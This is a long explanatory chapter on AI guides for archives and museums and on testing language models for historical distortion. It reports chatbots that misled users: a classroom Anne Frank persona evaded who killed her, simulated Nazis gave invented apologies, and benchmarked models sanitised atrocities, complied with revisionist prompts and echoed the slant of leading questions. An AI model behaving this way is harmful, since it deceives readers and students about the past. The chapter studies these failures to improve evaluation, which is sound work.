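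Users can easily misjudge how much such an assistant covers. Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* advertises 2.1 million documents. Finn and Khosrowi, in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, cite a 2024 description in which the assistant drew on 75,000 quality-checked files out of 1.5 million. The archive has probably added more since, but anyone who had read only the larger number would have put far too much weight on a search that found nothing.

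Language creates a similar problem. When the assistant launched, Euronews (2024) reported that the archives had previously been available only in French. The assistant takes questions in all 24 official EU languages, including questions about documents that nobody has translated. A student in Malta can get a summary of a French debate in Maltese, which is useful, but she can't check it against the source unless she reads French.

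Users usually take a gap in the collection for a fact about the past. "Parliament never debated this" may only mean that the record of the debate hasn't been digitised. A better answer would be "I found nothing in the files digitised so far", followed by the years those files cover.

### How an archive assistant finds an answer

The Parliament's assistant, known as Archibot, uses Anthropic's Claude to write its answers. Ludovic Delépine (2025), in *Future-proofing archives in the digital age*, explains from inside the Parliament how it works:

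1. Archivists process a fonds, the body of documents that one office, person or organisation produced, and load it with details such as each document's title, reference number and year.
2. Software cuts the documents into overlapping passages of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) and converts each passage into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a user asks a question, a keyword search picks the 10 best results and a search by meaning picks the 20 best.
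4. A further program ranks these 30 again. It keeps at most eight, and drops any that score below 40% of the top score.
5. Claude writes an answer from what remains. The developers set its "temperature" to 0, so that it takes the likeliest next word instead of sometimes choosing a less likely one.

Some of these settings affect what a user can safely conclude. The cut-off in step 4 is 40% of the best passage's score, so the other passages need 0.36 if the best scores 0.9, but only 0.08 if it scores 0.2. If the archive can't answer a question, the system will therefore still retrieve the least irrelevant passages unless another check stops them. Eight passages are also too few to support a claim such as "Parliament first raised the issue in 1971", because an earlier debate may have ranked ninth. The temperature setting makes answers more consistent, but the system can still repeat the same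 error.

Short passages can also lose their context. A member of the Parliament might quote an opponent's argument in one passage and reject it in the next. If the search returns only the first, the assistant may attribute the opponent's view to the speaker. The overlap between passages reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Delépine's claim that retrieval avoids hallucination by grounding responses in archival sources is too strong, as the Parliament's own test of 30 questions in French suggests. *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group that obtained the results, reports that Claude named "Robert Schuman 7" when asked about a first president. ICCL's account is inconsistent about whether the question concerned the European Commission or the Parliament. Schuman would be wrong for the Commission, whose first president was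 Walter Hallstein, but he is defensible for the Parliament because he led the assembly that began in 1958, though Paul-Henri Spaak had led its predecessor from 1952. ICCL suspects that the 7 came from a café's address in Brussels, but it could also be a stray source number.

That test used models that are now long out of date, so it is a poor guide to Archibot's current accuracy. ICCL's other finding is less dated. The Parliament's documents describe a system meant for researchers, archivists and historians, but the Parliament opened it to everyone. A pupil might copy down an error such as "Schuman 7" that a historian would question.

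The archive had good reason to want a wider public. In 2023 it received five visiting researchers and 259 document requests. Anthropic reports that Archibot cuts the time people spend searching and analysing documents by 80%. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, but speed matters for a huge collection that hardly anyone visits.

Finn and Khosrowi accept that such assistants are powerful finding aids, but object to presenting them as a source of ready answers about the past, which they call "instant history". A historian searches widely, chooses sources by stated criteria, asks who made each one and why, and compares the result with other people's research. An assistant goes from a handful of passages to a finished account, and its fluent prose hides the missing steps. In one of their examples, the National Library of Luxembourg's assistant suggested asking for a summary of what happened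 on 1 January 1944, when Germany was occupying Luxembourg and controlled its press. A summary of that day's newspapers could be completely faithful to its sources and still give the user the occupier's version of events.

People misread archives long before chatbots, but Finn and Khosrowi argue that assistants make the problem worse because they are more opaque and prone to error than the experts they stand in for. Their evidence that users are misled is thin. They ran no user study and rely mainly on press coverage and social media posts, including a LinkedIn comment that welcomed history "not filtered, not opinionated". Even so, their remedies would take little effort. An archive can call the output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer, state how many documents it draws on, and keep finding documents separate from interpreting them.

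### Comparing set-ups, and the error at the hinge

A builder can also choose how much freedom to give the model. *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge* (Werner, 2026) compares how four set-ups answered the same five questions from a Polish school textbook. The questions were whether Alexander of Macedon deserves to be called "Great", how serfdom looked to peasants and nobles, what opportunities and dangers come with treating the nation as the highest ideal, what Stalin's planned economy was and what effects it had, and what each side argued in the Brexit debate.

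Two of the set-ups could search the textbook. One was NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. The other was an agentic system, which breaks a task into steps, decides when to search and checks its own results. The remaining two were ordinary ChatGPT and ChatGPT with a persona, which was an instruction to think like an analytical researcher.

| Set-up | Textbook supplied | Average words per sentence | What Werner found |
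|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | No | 12.3 | Clear and generally accurate, but limited to obvious points |
| ChatGPT as a researcher | No | 17.5 | Separated claims about values from claims about facts, but strayed from the textbook |
| NotebookLM | Yes | 20.2 | Rich, essay-like and authoritative, with one badly wrong date |
| Agentic system | Yes | 16.9 | Kept to the task and the chronology, but sounded formulaic |

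In its answer about Stalin, NotebookLM gave 1792 instead of 1927 as the year he moved away from the New Economic Policy, which had allowed some private trade. The rest of the passage made sense, going from the old policy through central planning to its effects. Werner calls this a "hinge-fact failure", in which one key fact is wrong in an otherwise coherent story.

The error shows that a system given a good textbook can still get a date wrong. The style matters too, because the system that sounded most like a textbook made the mistake. Werner doesn't use the error to rank the four systems, and twenty answers from a single day aren't enough to do so.

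Most readers would catch 1792, so a plausible error is more dangerous. Suppose the logging town's guide retrieves the tax rolls but dates them to 1932 instead of 1922. It still describes the five households and their cabins, but now they arrive after the company, as settlers following jobs. A visitor would notice nothing odd. A support score would count the wrong year as a single false claim, although it changes who came first.

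The specification should therefore mark the dates, names and numbers that are essential to a story. Software can then compare each one in an answer with the passage the answer cites. Comparing it with the whole book would be too lenient, because a date that is wrong for one event may appear elsewhere in the book for another. A Polish history textbook, for example, may well contain 1792, the year Russia invaded Poland. Even checking against the right passage won't catch a year that appears there but is attached to the wrong event in the answer, so people still need to check the marked details in the most common answers.

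### Who appears to be speaking

A guide that speaks in the third person, as most do, can compare sources, attribute a claim and admit that nobody knows. In *Generative AI as an Adaptive Narrative Layer for Cultural Heritage*, Ardissono, Geninatti Cossatin and colleagues propose that generated narratives should distinguish established facts, scholarly interpretations and speculative reconstructions. They would also let curators approve the sources and limit what the system tells, and would make each passage traceable to its evidence. They report no test of the proposal, but a third-person guide can make all of these distinctions without sounding strange.

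They also warn about tailoring a narration to each visitor's interests. A visitor who tells a guide at Hashima that she likes engineering might hear about shafts, pumps and sea walls and never learn who was forced to dig the coal. She would probably enjoy the tour without knowing what she had missed. A builder can prevent this by letting visitors' preferences change the examples and the level of detail but never the core facts.

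Third-person narration can also strip testimony of its emotion. Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust* reports that the Cornell historian Jan Burzlaff tested ChatGPT on survivors' accounts and concluded that it "essentially ignores" the emotional extent of what they endured. Makers of talking historical figures hope to avoid this loss by having the figures speak in the first person.

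In January 2025 Henrik Schönemann, a historian in Berlin, tried a chatbot that the Utah company SchoolAI had made for classrooms and that played Anne Frank. According to Wilkins, in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank*, the chatbot steered him away from the question of who was responsible for her death with a reply that began "Instead of focusing on blame", then asked how history could help build a more tolerant world. He called the chatbot "a kind of grave-robbing" and said it violated every premise of Holocaust education.

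SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) gives the company's side. Its staff found no instruction that directly minimised the Holocaust. They had told the chatbot to keep its answers short, stay in character and stick to the theme of a lesson, and together these ordinary instructions produced evasive answers to questions like "Who killed you?" The company defended role-play as a way to engage students while teachers watch the conversations on a live dashboard and can explain that the character is not real. Teachers it consulted liked the characters and found them "mostly accurate", though they sometimes wanted more detail and direct citations. These teachers already used the product, so their approval is weak evidence of what the students learned.

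SchoolAI then changed its instructions so that the figures would answer hard questions directly. In its sample of the new version, the character says that she died in Bergen-Belsen, and a bracketed note explains that the Nazi regime carried out the Holocaust. This is a clear improvement, but it leaves the most important fact to a third-person narrator. The character then adds that "despite the tragedy" she believed in the goodness of people. The real Anne Frank wrote her famous line about people being good at heart in July 1944, while still in hiding, and no writing of hers from the camps survives. A pupil would conclude that she kept that belief until she died, though nobody knows whether she did.

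A simulated figure usually fails by stating an opinion or feeling the real person never expressed. Users hear it in that person's own voice, which makes it seem authoritative. An earlier app offered 20,000 historical figures, and The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* reported that its versions of unrepentant Nazis apologised for the Holocaust. The apologies may have come from a wish to avoid offence, but they gave users a false account of what those men thought.

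An invented character avoids putting words in a real person's mouth. The State Library of Queensland (2024) created "Charlie", a fictional First World War soldier, to guide people through its collection of letters, diaries and other first-hand accounts. The developers also indexed newspapers and official histories, and the chatbot links to items in the collection. According to the library's FAQ, a button copies the conversation with its date and time so that users can cite it or report a mistake. However, Charlie can present a private letter and an official history in the same soldier's voice, so a student who doesn't follow the links may mistake a general's view of a battle for a soldier's.

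In Dimensions in Testimony, the USC Shoah Foundation, which collects testimony from survivors of genocide, instead uses recorded answers and generates no new words. According to the foundation, an interviewer asks a survivor roughly 1,000 questions in front of a ring of cameras and saves each answer as a separate clip. When a visitor asks a question, software turns it into search terms, finds the most suitable answer and plays it. Gamber (2025), in *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs*, reports that more than a dozen museums use the recordings.

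The foundation wants people to be able to ask witnesses questions long after the witnesses have died. Survivors have helped shape the project since 2010. They can stop the recording or take a break whenever they like, and the foundation promises them and their families that it won't edit or censor any response. Staff later review the logs and relink questions that brought up the wrong clip.

This method fails mainly by playing the wrong clip, which can mislead visitors. Suppose a visitor asks a survivor whether he forgave the guards, and the software plays his answer about forgiving his brother. Every word is his, but the visitor leaves with a false idea of what the survivor thinks about the guards. Staff can at least trace the error easily, because they can see the question and the clip side by side. The software also has no recorded answer to a question that nobody asked the survivor in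 the studio, so the choice of the 1,000 questions creates the kind of silences that Trouillot locates in the making of sources.

Pictures raise the same issue as voices. In June 2025 the World Jewish Congress released a 23-second AI-generated clip of Anne Frank writing at a desk. Axelrod, in *Is AI Enhancing or Denigrating Holocaust Content?*, quotes a survivor's daughter who found it "so incredible", and describes a debate among educators and historians about such material. Only one real film of Anne Frank is known to exist, so a viewer who sees the new clip without its label could easily mistake it for a second real one.

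Recordings are the safest choice where they exist, but they exist for few people and few periods. The logging town's guide could combine methods by speaking in the third person, introducing the 1986 interview with the woman's age and the date, and playing her own words about the cabins. It could do the same for the flood story if an elder agreed to record it, so that nobody at the river mouth would hear sentences a model made up presented as an ancestor's words.

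### What to do where the record is silent

Even a well-chosen collection will contain nothing about some of the questions visitors most want to ask. For example, no document explains why the five families came to the logging town. The guide can say that nobody knows, offer possible explanations marked as guesses, or make something up.

The strongest argument for saying more than "nobody knows" comes from the history of slavery. In a 2008 essay, the American scholar Saidiya Hartman described a method called critical fabulation, using the case of Venus, a girl who died on a slave ship. Almost all that survives about Venus is a mention in the captain's murder trial. The people who ran the slave trade decided what to record, so a historian who stays within the records accepts their decision about whose life was worth describing. Hartman instead tells stories about what might have happened, bases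 them on what historians know of the setting, and never presents them as fact.

In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do something similar on a large scale. They started with 20,686 documents of Black history and thought. To make sure the models were guessing rather than reproducing memorized text, they discarded documents that overlapped heavily with the published training text of OLMo-2, a family of open models. They then chose 156 people who rarely appeared in that text and used another model to draw up a timeline of each person's life from the remaining documents, typically six one-sentence events.

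The researchers hid one event at a time, gave each model the rest of the timeline and the date range of the missing event, and asked it to write the missing sentence. Software scored how similar the model's sentence was to the hidden one. A score of 73.13 or more counted as correct, a threshold the researchers set by matching one annotator's judgements.

Most models got fewer than half right. GPT-5-chat scored 51.0% with the basic instructions. It did best, at 59.7%, when the researchers also told it what type of event was missing and used a prompt designed to encourage creative answers. Other prompts of this kind lowered scores, and one that asked for hallucinated content cut GPT-5-chat's to 35.9%. Average accuracy across the models was 44.8% for events about a person's role, such as a job, and 24.9% for thoughts and opinions.

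The low score for thoughts is a serious problem for this use, because a person's inner life is what the records of slavery most often lack and what a storyteller most wants to supply. Newer models may guess better, but where the record has a real gap, there is no hidden sentence to check their guesses against.

Answers labelled "correct" can also contain details that are missing from the source. One timeline concerns Tyrone Guyton, a 14-year-old whom police officers shot dead in California in 1973. It records that in 1974 the officers had still not been indicted, which outraged the community. Asked to supply this entry, two models wrote that a grand jury had refused to indict the officers, and a third wrote that the Black Panther Party had organised a rally in Oakland. All three sentences passed the threshold, though the source sentence mentions neither a grand jury nor a rally. A historian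 could treat the rally as a lead and look for it in the newspapers, but a museum visitor who heard about it from a guide would believe it happened.

Sui and colleagues intend the method for scholars, who would receive several possible versions instead of one. They also call for safeguards and a record of where each claim comes from. Yet their task rewards a model for filling a gap with a single confident sentence, whereas Hartman's essay makes restraint part of the method, including a refusal to fill the gaps or give the story closure.

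Conservation doctrine is stricter than either, since the Venice Charter requires restoration to stop where conjecture begins. Part of the reason is that a guessed wall can cover or destroy physical evidence and may stand for a century. There is a better case for allowing marked speculation in a narration, because a guessed sentence leaves the archive untouched. But a sentence is much easier to copy than a wall. A pupil can paste it into an essay without the words "perhaps" or "one possibility is", and a later model may learn it from a website as fact.

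By default, most guides should say what the records leave out and explain why. A visitor learns far more from "The company kept a payroll but never listed the people already living at the river mouth" than from "no records survive", and the omission is also evidence about the company. Marked alternatives are useful when there is evidence to base them on. If the guide had letters from neighbouring families who came to work at a cannery, it could say that the five families may have come for the same reason, though no document shows it. Staff should write or approve such passages in advance, and invented details should appear only in work presented as fiction.

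A spoken guide has no italics or footnotes, so it has to mark a guess in words, and do so again in any later answer that relies on the guess. If a visitor asks what happened when the cannery closed and the guide replies that the families had to find other work, it is now treating its earlier guess that they worked there as fact. Testers who check only first answers will miss this error.

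## Testing models on contested events

A museum can grade its own guide against an event specification. To find out how language models handle contested history more generally, researchers ask several models about many events and compare their failure rates. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* does this with HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset covering 500 events from 45 countries and regions. Ortu, Yook and colleagues presented an earlier version in *Preserving Historical Truth* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

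### How HistoricalMisinfo works

For each event, the researchers wrote two short accounts. The factual one follows mainstream scholarship, and the revisionist one is a distortion that a government or political movement has promoted. For the Kyshtym disaster, the revisionist account calls the explosion a small industrial accident and dismisses reports of radiation as rumours or foreign lies.

Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, then wrote eleven prompts about each event, one in each of these formats: a plain question, a textbook chapter, a structured data record, a newspaper article, a correction of a faulty article, a social media post, a commemorative speech, a debate, a museum label, a policy brief and a fact check. It was told to keep these 5,500 prompts neutral, and five models answered all of them. A second set of prompts used the same formats but pushed for the revisionist account, for example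 by asking the model to defend a country against "false accusations".

Three model judges (GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B) were given both accounts and graded the answers. Each judge first decided whether an answer was closer to the factual account, and the answer passed if at least two judges decided that it was. Each judge then scored failed answers from 1 to 4. A score of 1 meant that the answer presented the revisionist account as true, 2 meant sanitisation, 3 meant false balance, and 4 meant that the answer included the core facts but had smaller flaws.

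| Model | Failed answers, neutral prompts | Failed answers, prompts asking for the revisionist account |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 31.6% | 96.9% |

With neutral prompts, the models almost never presented the revisionist account as true. Such answers made up 0.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures, or about one in a thousand of all its answers, and 4.2% of Mistral's failures. Sanitisation and false balance together made up 71.5% to 86.3% of each model's failures. GPT-4.1-mini's failures were mostly sanitisation, while Grok's most common failure was false balance. The researchers' examples of sanitisation include calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". Only a reader who already knew about the genocide would notice the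 euphemism.

Social media posts, museum labels, debates and commemorative speeches had the highest failure rates. Fact checks, data records and textbook chapters had the lowest. Length is probably part of the reason, since a post had 280 characters and a label had 80 to 100 words, while a textbook chapter had at least 700. But speeches of 350 to 400 words also did badly, so their ceremonial purpose may matter too.

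The scoring also explains some of the difference. Debate prompts asked for arguments on both sides, but judges had to fail any answer that did not leave the reader with the factual account. A model could fail for writing only the two paragraphs the user wanted. Some label prompts were also vague, such as one that asked about an industrial accident in 1957 without naming Kyshtym.

Failure rates also varied by country. Models failed on 38.4% of answers about Guinea, compared with 12.2% for Russia and the Soviet Union and 11.4% for Germany. The researchers suggest that models have seen fewer good English sources on less documented countries. Guinea's rate is based on 50 events, so it is more reliable than Iran's 52.7%, which is based on one. But the entries on Guinea may be flawed. One published example gives 1960 as the date of the country's "Cultural Revolution" in its title, but its factual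 account says the revolution began in 1968. A model answering a prompt based on such an entry could be marked as failing even though it gave the correct date.

### How much the result depends on the judge

The three judges evaluated the same answers but often disagreed. Their estimates of GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate on neutral prompts ranged from 8.3% to 28.2%.

| Model | Neutral: GPT-5-nano | Neutral: Qwen3 | Neutral: Gemma 3 | Revisionist: GPT-5-nano | Revisionist: Qwen3 | Revisionist: Gemma 3 |
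|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 16.0% | 7.9% | 18.1% | 76.8% | 75.0% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.2% | 8.3% | 28.2% | 71.7% | 71.6% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2% | 11.2% | 25.6% | 95.1% | 93.0% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 26.7% | 18.5% | 33.4% | 95.9% | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.3% | 28.5% | 39.1% | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.3% |

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, the choice of judge changed which models appeared to resist revisionist prompts best. GPT-5-nano and Qwen3 rated Grok and GPT-4.1-mini the most resistant, while Gemma 3 rated them the least resistant. A buyer who relied on a single judge could therefore pick the wrong model. The paper argues that the choice of judge changes the percentages but not the comparison between models. That is false for revisionist prompts but nearly true for neutral ones, where all three judges rated Grok best and Mistral worst.

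The researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.656 for pass or fail, but only 0.351 or 0.306 on the four-point scale, depending on how heavily the formula penalises large disagreements. The split between sanitisation and false balance is therefore a rough estimate. The two stages also sometimes conflict. Almost a quarter of the scores for Qwen3-32B's failed answers were 4s, meaning a judge thought the answer clearly admitted the core facts.

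To check the judges, the researchers asked five graduate students in language technology to grade 30 answers. The judges' majority verdict matched the students' on 86.2% of them. With so few answers, the true figure could be anywhere between about 70% and 95%, and there is little evidence on whether the judges are too strict or too lenient. The students used the same pair of reference accounts as the judges, so their grades can show whether a judge applies a reference the way a person would, but not whether the reference is right. No historian helped write or check the references.

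The choice of events also limits the results. China, Russia and the Soviet Union, Germany, Japan, Guinea, North Korea and the Philippines account for 84.2% of the entries, and more than half of the events fall between 1945 and 1990. The researchers left out Turkey because they thought other entries already covered genocide denial. The dataset also has no entries listed under Belgium, France or Spain, so it is a poor test of how models narrate those countries' colonial rule.

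The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about chatbots in general. The finding that models leave things out far more often than they deny them is more reliable, because denials were only 1–4% of failures and only an enormous error by the judges could hide a majority.

### When a user asks for the revisionist account

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* treats the high failure rates on revisionist prompts as a serious weakness in all five models. But people have good reasons to ask for a discredited account. A teacher may want pupils to analyse a Soviet press statement, and a novelist may need a character who believes it.

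The judges' instructions for the four-point scale make some allowance for this by reserving the lowest score for answers that present the revisionist account as objective truth. But the rates in the table come from the pass-or-fail stage, which groups those answers with ones that only described the revisionist view without correcting it. The rates show that the models usually went along with the user, but not how many answers would have deceived a reader.

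A fairer test would account for who will read the text and what they will think it is. The table applies this test to four requests about Kyshtym.

| Request | Reasonable response | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Write the statement a Soviet official might have given in 1958 | Write it, and label it as an imitation of the official line | A reader could mistake it for a real statement or a true account |
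| Give the best case that the accident was minor | Give the case, then the evidence against it | The answer leaves out the evacuation and the secrecy |
| Write a museum label showing that the accident was minor | Explain the problem and offer an accurate label | The label says what the user asked for |
| Confirm in a fact check that the accident harmed nobody | Report what the evidence shows | The fact check confirms the claim |

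The last two are failures whatever the user wants, because people who read a label or a fact check never see the request that produced it. A museum guide should be stricter than a general chatbot even with the first request, because visitors nearby may hear the imitation without hearing it labeled as one.

Someone can delete the label and post the rest, and a chatbot that writes persuasive denial in seconds makes propaganda easier to produce. Developers therefore have good reason to measure how often chatbots comply with requests for denial, but they should report this separately from the failure rate on ordinary questions. Otherwise a chatbot that complies with a teacher's request could look as unreliable as one that misleads a pupil.

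### Sampling error and judge error

A failure rate from a test is an estimate, and a small test gives a rough one. Suppose a tester collects 200 narrations from a guide and 10% of them fail. If the narrations are independent of one another, the usual 95% margin of error is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.042$$

*p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of narrations. The guide's true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 14%, so a rival guide that failed 13% of the time on a test of the same size might be no worse. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many narrations.

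Detecting rare errors also requires large samples. If none of the 200 narrations blames the wrong party for a death, the true rate of that error could still be about 1.5%, enough for several visitors a day to hear it in a busy museum.

Narrations about the same event are usually not independent, because a model that misunderstands Kyshtym will probably get it wrong in every format. This reduces the amount of information in the sample:

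$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

In this formula, *m* is the number of narrations per event, and *r* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 200 narrations cover 20 events, ten for each, and *r* is 0.3, they carry only as much information as about 54 independent narrations, and the margin rises from 4 points to 8. HistoricalMisinfo has 55 neutral answers for every event, so its 27,500 answers carry much less information than 27,500 independent ones would.

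A larger sample does nothing about a judge that makes mistakes. To correct for those, the tester needs two figures from answers that people have graded. Sensitivity is the share of bad narrations that the judge fails, and specificity is the share of good narrations that it passes. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, and it fails 20% of a guide's narrations. The true failure rate is then about 13%:

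$$\frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.20 + 0.90 - 1}{0.85 + 0.90 - 1} \approx 0.13$$

In a batch of 1,000 narrations, about 133 would be bad, and the judge would catch 113 of them. It would also fail 87 of the 867 good ones, bringing the total it failed to 200, or the 20% that the tester saw. If a museum deleted every narration the judge failed, nearly half of the deleted ones would be good.

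Small errors in the figures used for the correction can change the result considerably. If the judge's specificity were 85% instead of 90%, the true rate would be about 7%, and if it were 95%, the rate would be about 19%. To measure a specificity of 90% to within about 4 points, people would have to grade about 200 good narrations, for the same reason as in the first calculation, so a check of 30 answers is far too small. Testers should also measure the judge's accuracy separately for each language and format, because a judge that is accurate on English labels may make errors on Russian speeches.

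### How the language of the question changes the answer

HistoricalMisinfo is in English, but many contested histories divide people who speak different languages. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the language of a question affects whom a model credits with an invention. It covers 21 disputes, such as whether Alexander Popov or Guglielmo Marconi invented the radio, using 1,380 prompts in twelve languages. Eleven models answered each prompt five times in June 2026, giving 75,896 usable answers.

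Most answers acknowledged a dispute, and only 4.6% presented one inventor as settled fact without naming a rival. But the language of the question greatly affected which inventors the models named. They named Popov in 85% of answers in Russian and about half of those in other languages. Mentions of Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, rose by 19 percentage points in Chinese. Mentions of Alberto Santos-Dumont, the Brazilian aviation pioneer, rose by 15 points in Portuguese.

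In every language, the models named the famous figures Bell, Newton, the Wright brothers and Marconi in 98–100% of the relevant answers. Across all the disputes, though, asking in the language associated with an inventor raised the odds of the models naming that person by about 80%, after adjustment for answer length and other factors. The effect was larger for inventors whom their countries commemorate more, with statues, stamps or national holidays.

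The probable cause is that writing in Russian mentions Popov more often, so a model answering in Russian is more likely to name him. Guey and colleagues counted only whether an answer named Popov, so their result doesn't show that the model ranks him above Marconi in Russian. Some of their questions also named two candidates, which makes both likely to appear in the answer, so the effect may be larger when a user simply asks who invented the radio.

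The dispute over who invented the radio is mild, but a similar effect at Hashima would matter a great deal. A guide could mention forced labour to visitors who ask in Korean and leave it out for those who ask in Japanese, without saying anything false to either group.

Guey and colleagues used two model judges, neither of which graded answers from its own model. The judges agreed 98.4% of the time on whether an answer named a particular person, but 79.1% of the time on whether it presented the credit as settled, partly disputed or fully open. Testers will get more reliable results by asking a judge whether a label mentions the evacuation than by asking whether the label is balanced.

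All but one of the models tested on inventions are newer than the small and mid-sized models that answered the HistoricalMisinfo prompts. The newer ones include GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3. Their low rate of one-sided answers is encouraging, but questions about inventions don't show whether a model will play down an atrocity. Developers have released stronger models since June, so a museum should test the system it plans to use.

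*High-Risk Memories?* (2026) tested three AI applications on 74 prompts about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, including questions about the number of victims, the perpetrators and who bears the guilt. Each application received every prompt in English, Ukrainian and Russian, which produced 666 answers. The researchers also checked for moralising, because a chatbot that adds the same abstract lesson to very different massacres obscures the differences between them and claims a moral authority it doesn't have.

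### Memorials, Nordic history and heritage texts

Some researchers read a small number of answers closely instead of scoring thousands. González Cantera and Bonacchi (2025), in *ChatGPT’s interpretation of contested memoryscapes favours the voice of current governments*, asked ChatGPT-4o in Spanish and English about three memorial sites. The Valley of the Fallen in Spain held the dictator Francisco Franco's tomb until 2019. The ESMA museum in Buenos Aires occupies a navy school where Argentina's military dictatorship tortured prisoners. The third is a monument in Chile to Salvador Allende, the president whom the army overthrew in 1973. The questions progressed from simple to harder, and the researchers analysed the wording of the answers in its political and historical context.

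The study found that ChatGPT-4o favored dominant, pro-capitalist views and those of current governments, and that far-right rhetoric often reinforced this preference, particularly in Spanish. A pass-or-fail judge could easily miss such a slant in answers with no factual errors. But "government-aligned" must mean different things in the three countries. When the study came out, left-wing parties led the governments of Spain and Chile, while the right-wing president Javier Milei governed Argentina. An answer that follows the Spanish government on Franco's monument would usually conflict with the far right's view. Because the study covered only one model and three sites, it is better evidence that a slant can occur than of how common it is.

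Pelevina and Mervaala (2026), in *Whose story wins?*, compared ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral's chatbot in Finnish, Swedish and English between August 2025 and January 2026. Their prompts covered colonialism, NATO and resistance to climate policy in the Nordic countries. When they asked directly about colonialism, all three chatbots discussed it, and the answers mentioned the colonisation of Sápmi, the homeland of the Indigenous Sámi people, and state policies of forced assimilation. When they asked about the oil industry or NATO without mentioning Indigenous peoples, the answers included almost no Sámi perspectives. Even the answers about colonialism mostly listed the colonisers and gave little of the Sámi point of view.

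The chatbots also tended to follow the slant of the question. When asked how NATO's growing presence in the region improves Indigenous peoples' security, ChatGPT and Mistral described better infrastructure and healthcare. When asked how it undermines their security, they described military land use and a lack of consultation with local people. DeepSeek criticized NATO in both cases and sometimes gave the Chinese government's position.

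Translation caused some of the differences. In Finnish, ChatGPT and DeepSeek took *ilmastoestäminen*, the word for obstructing climate policy, to mean obstructing climate change, which is nearly the opposite. The researchers fixed this by adding the English term in brackets. When asked about the Finnish forest industry's "responsibility", the chatbots repeated the industry's own success story, and Mistral wrote that companies "work closely with local communities, landowners, and Indigenous Sámi people". The Finnish prompt may have invited a favourable answer by using *vastuullisuus*, a word that companies use for their own responsible conduct.

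Pelevina and Mervaala changed their prompts between rounds to draw out competing accounts and didn't grade the answers against a fixed standard. This approach is a sensible way to discover what a test should look for, but it can't produce a failure rate. They also warn that commercial chatbots change so often that other researchers may not be able to repeat the study.

In *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five small open models on 1,066 questions about heritage. They sent each question ten times and limited answers to 70 words. GPT-4o graded the answers first, and heritage professionals graded the roughly 70% for which its grades were uncertain. A second group of professionals repeated the work, and the graders discussed any disagreements. The paper gives the number of professionals as 17 in one place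 and 13 in another.

More than 65% of the texts had at least one of eight faults. Failure rates were highest, at around 90%, in representation and communication, which includes museum exhibitions and interpretation at sites. One model's answer showed the kind of sanitisation that HistoricalMisinfo tests for. It said an American museum had "purchased" its Benin Bronzes and played down the fact that British forces had looted them.

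But the eight faults vary widely in seriousness. The most common was irrelevance, followed by wrong details. Bu and colleagues also counted admissions of ignorance as a fault, although a good guide should often admit to not knowing. They faulted another answer for supporting the removal of a Confederate general's statue without giving the opposing view, which is a complaint about values rather than facts.

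The choice of models probably raised the total as well. The paper links to the base versions of the five models, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. Such models often give off-topic answers, which would help explain why irrelevance was so common. The 65% figure is therefore weak evidence about a current museum guide, but the study's use of two rounds of professional graders is worth copying.

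### Why testers should ask more than once

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a single answer may be unusually good or bad. Celli and Samal show this problem in *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models*. They asked three American and three Chinese models to fill in a table about five countries between 1600 and 2000, with codes for population, territory, social structure and the source of elite power. The Chinese models attributed elite power more to force, and the American models more to wealth.

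Perplexity's R1 1776, one of the American models, is a version of DeepSeek R1, one of the Chinese models, that Perplexity modified to remove Chinese censorship. That change shouldn't affect figures for territory, which is a matter of record, but the two models' territory figures had a correlation of only 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Each model filled in the table only once, so nobody can say how much of the contrast over elite power is also due to such variation.

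Repeated runs also catch failures that happen only sometimes. If a guide omits the looting of the Benin Bronzes in one answer out of ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing it, five runs have a 41% chance, and ten runs 65%. The tester has to report every run. Bu and colleagues ran each question ten times but classified it by the majority of the answers, so a fault that appeared in three of the ten could be missing from the results, even though three out of ten museum visitors would hear it.

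### A test plan

A museum could combine these lessons in a test of its own guide. The numbers in this plan suit a medium-sized museum, and a small one could use fewer events.

| What to vary | Plan | Problem it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 20 events with written specifications, both famous and local | A guide that does well only on well-documented history |
| Languages | Three, including the languages of the groups in the dispute | Facts or people that appear in one language and not in another |
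| Formats | A short label, a spoken answer and a longer explanation | Omissions in short or ceremonial texts |
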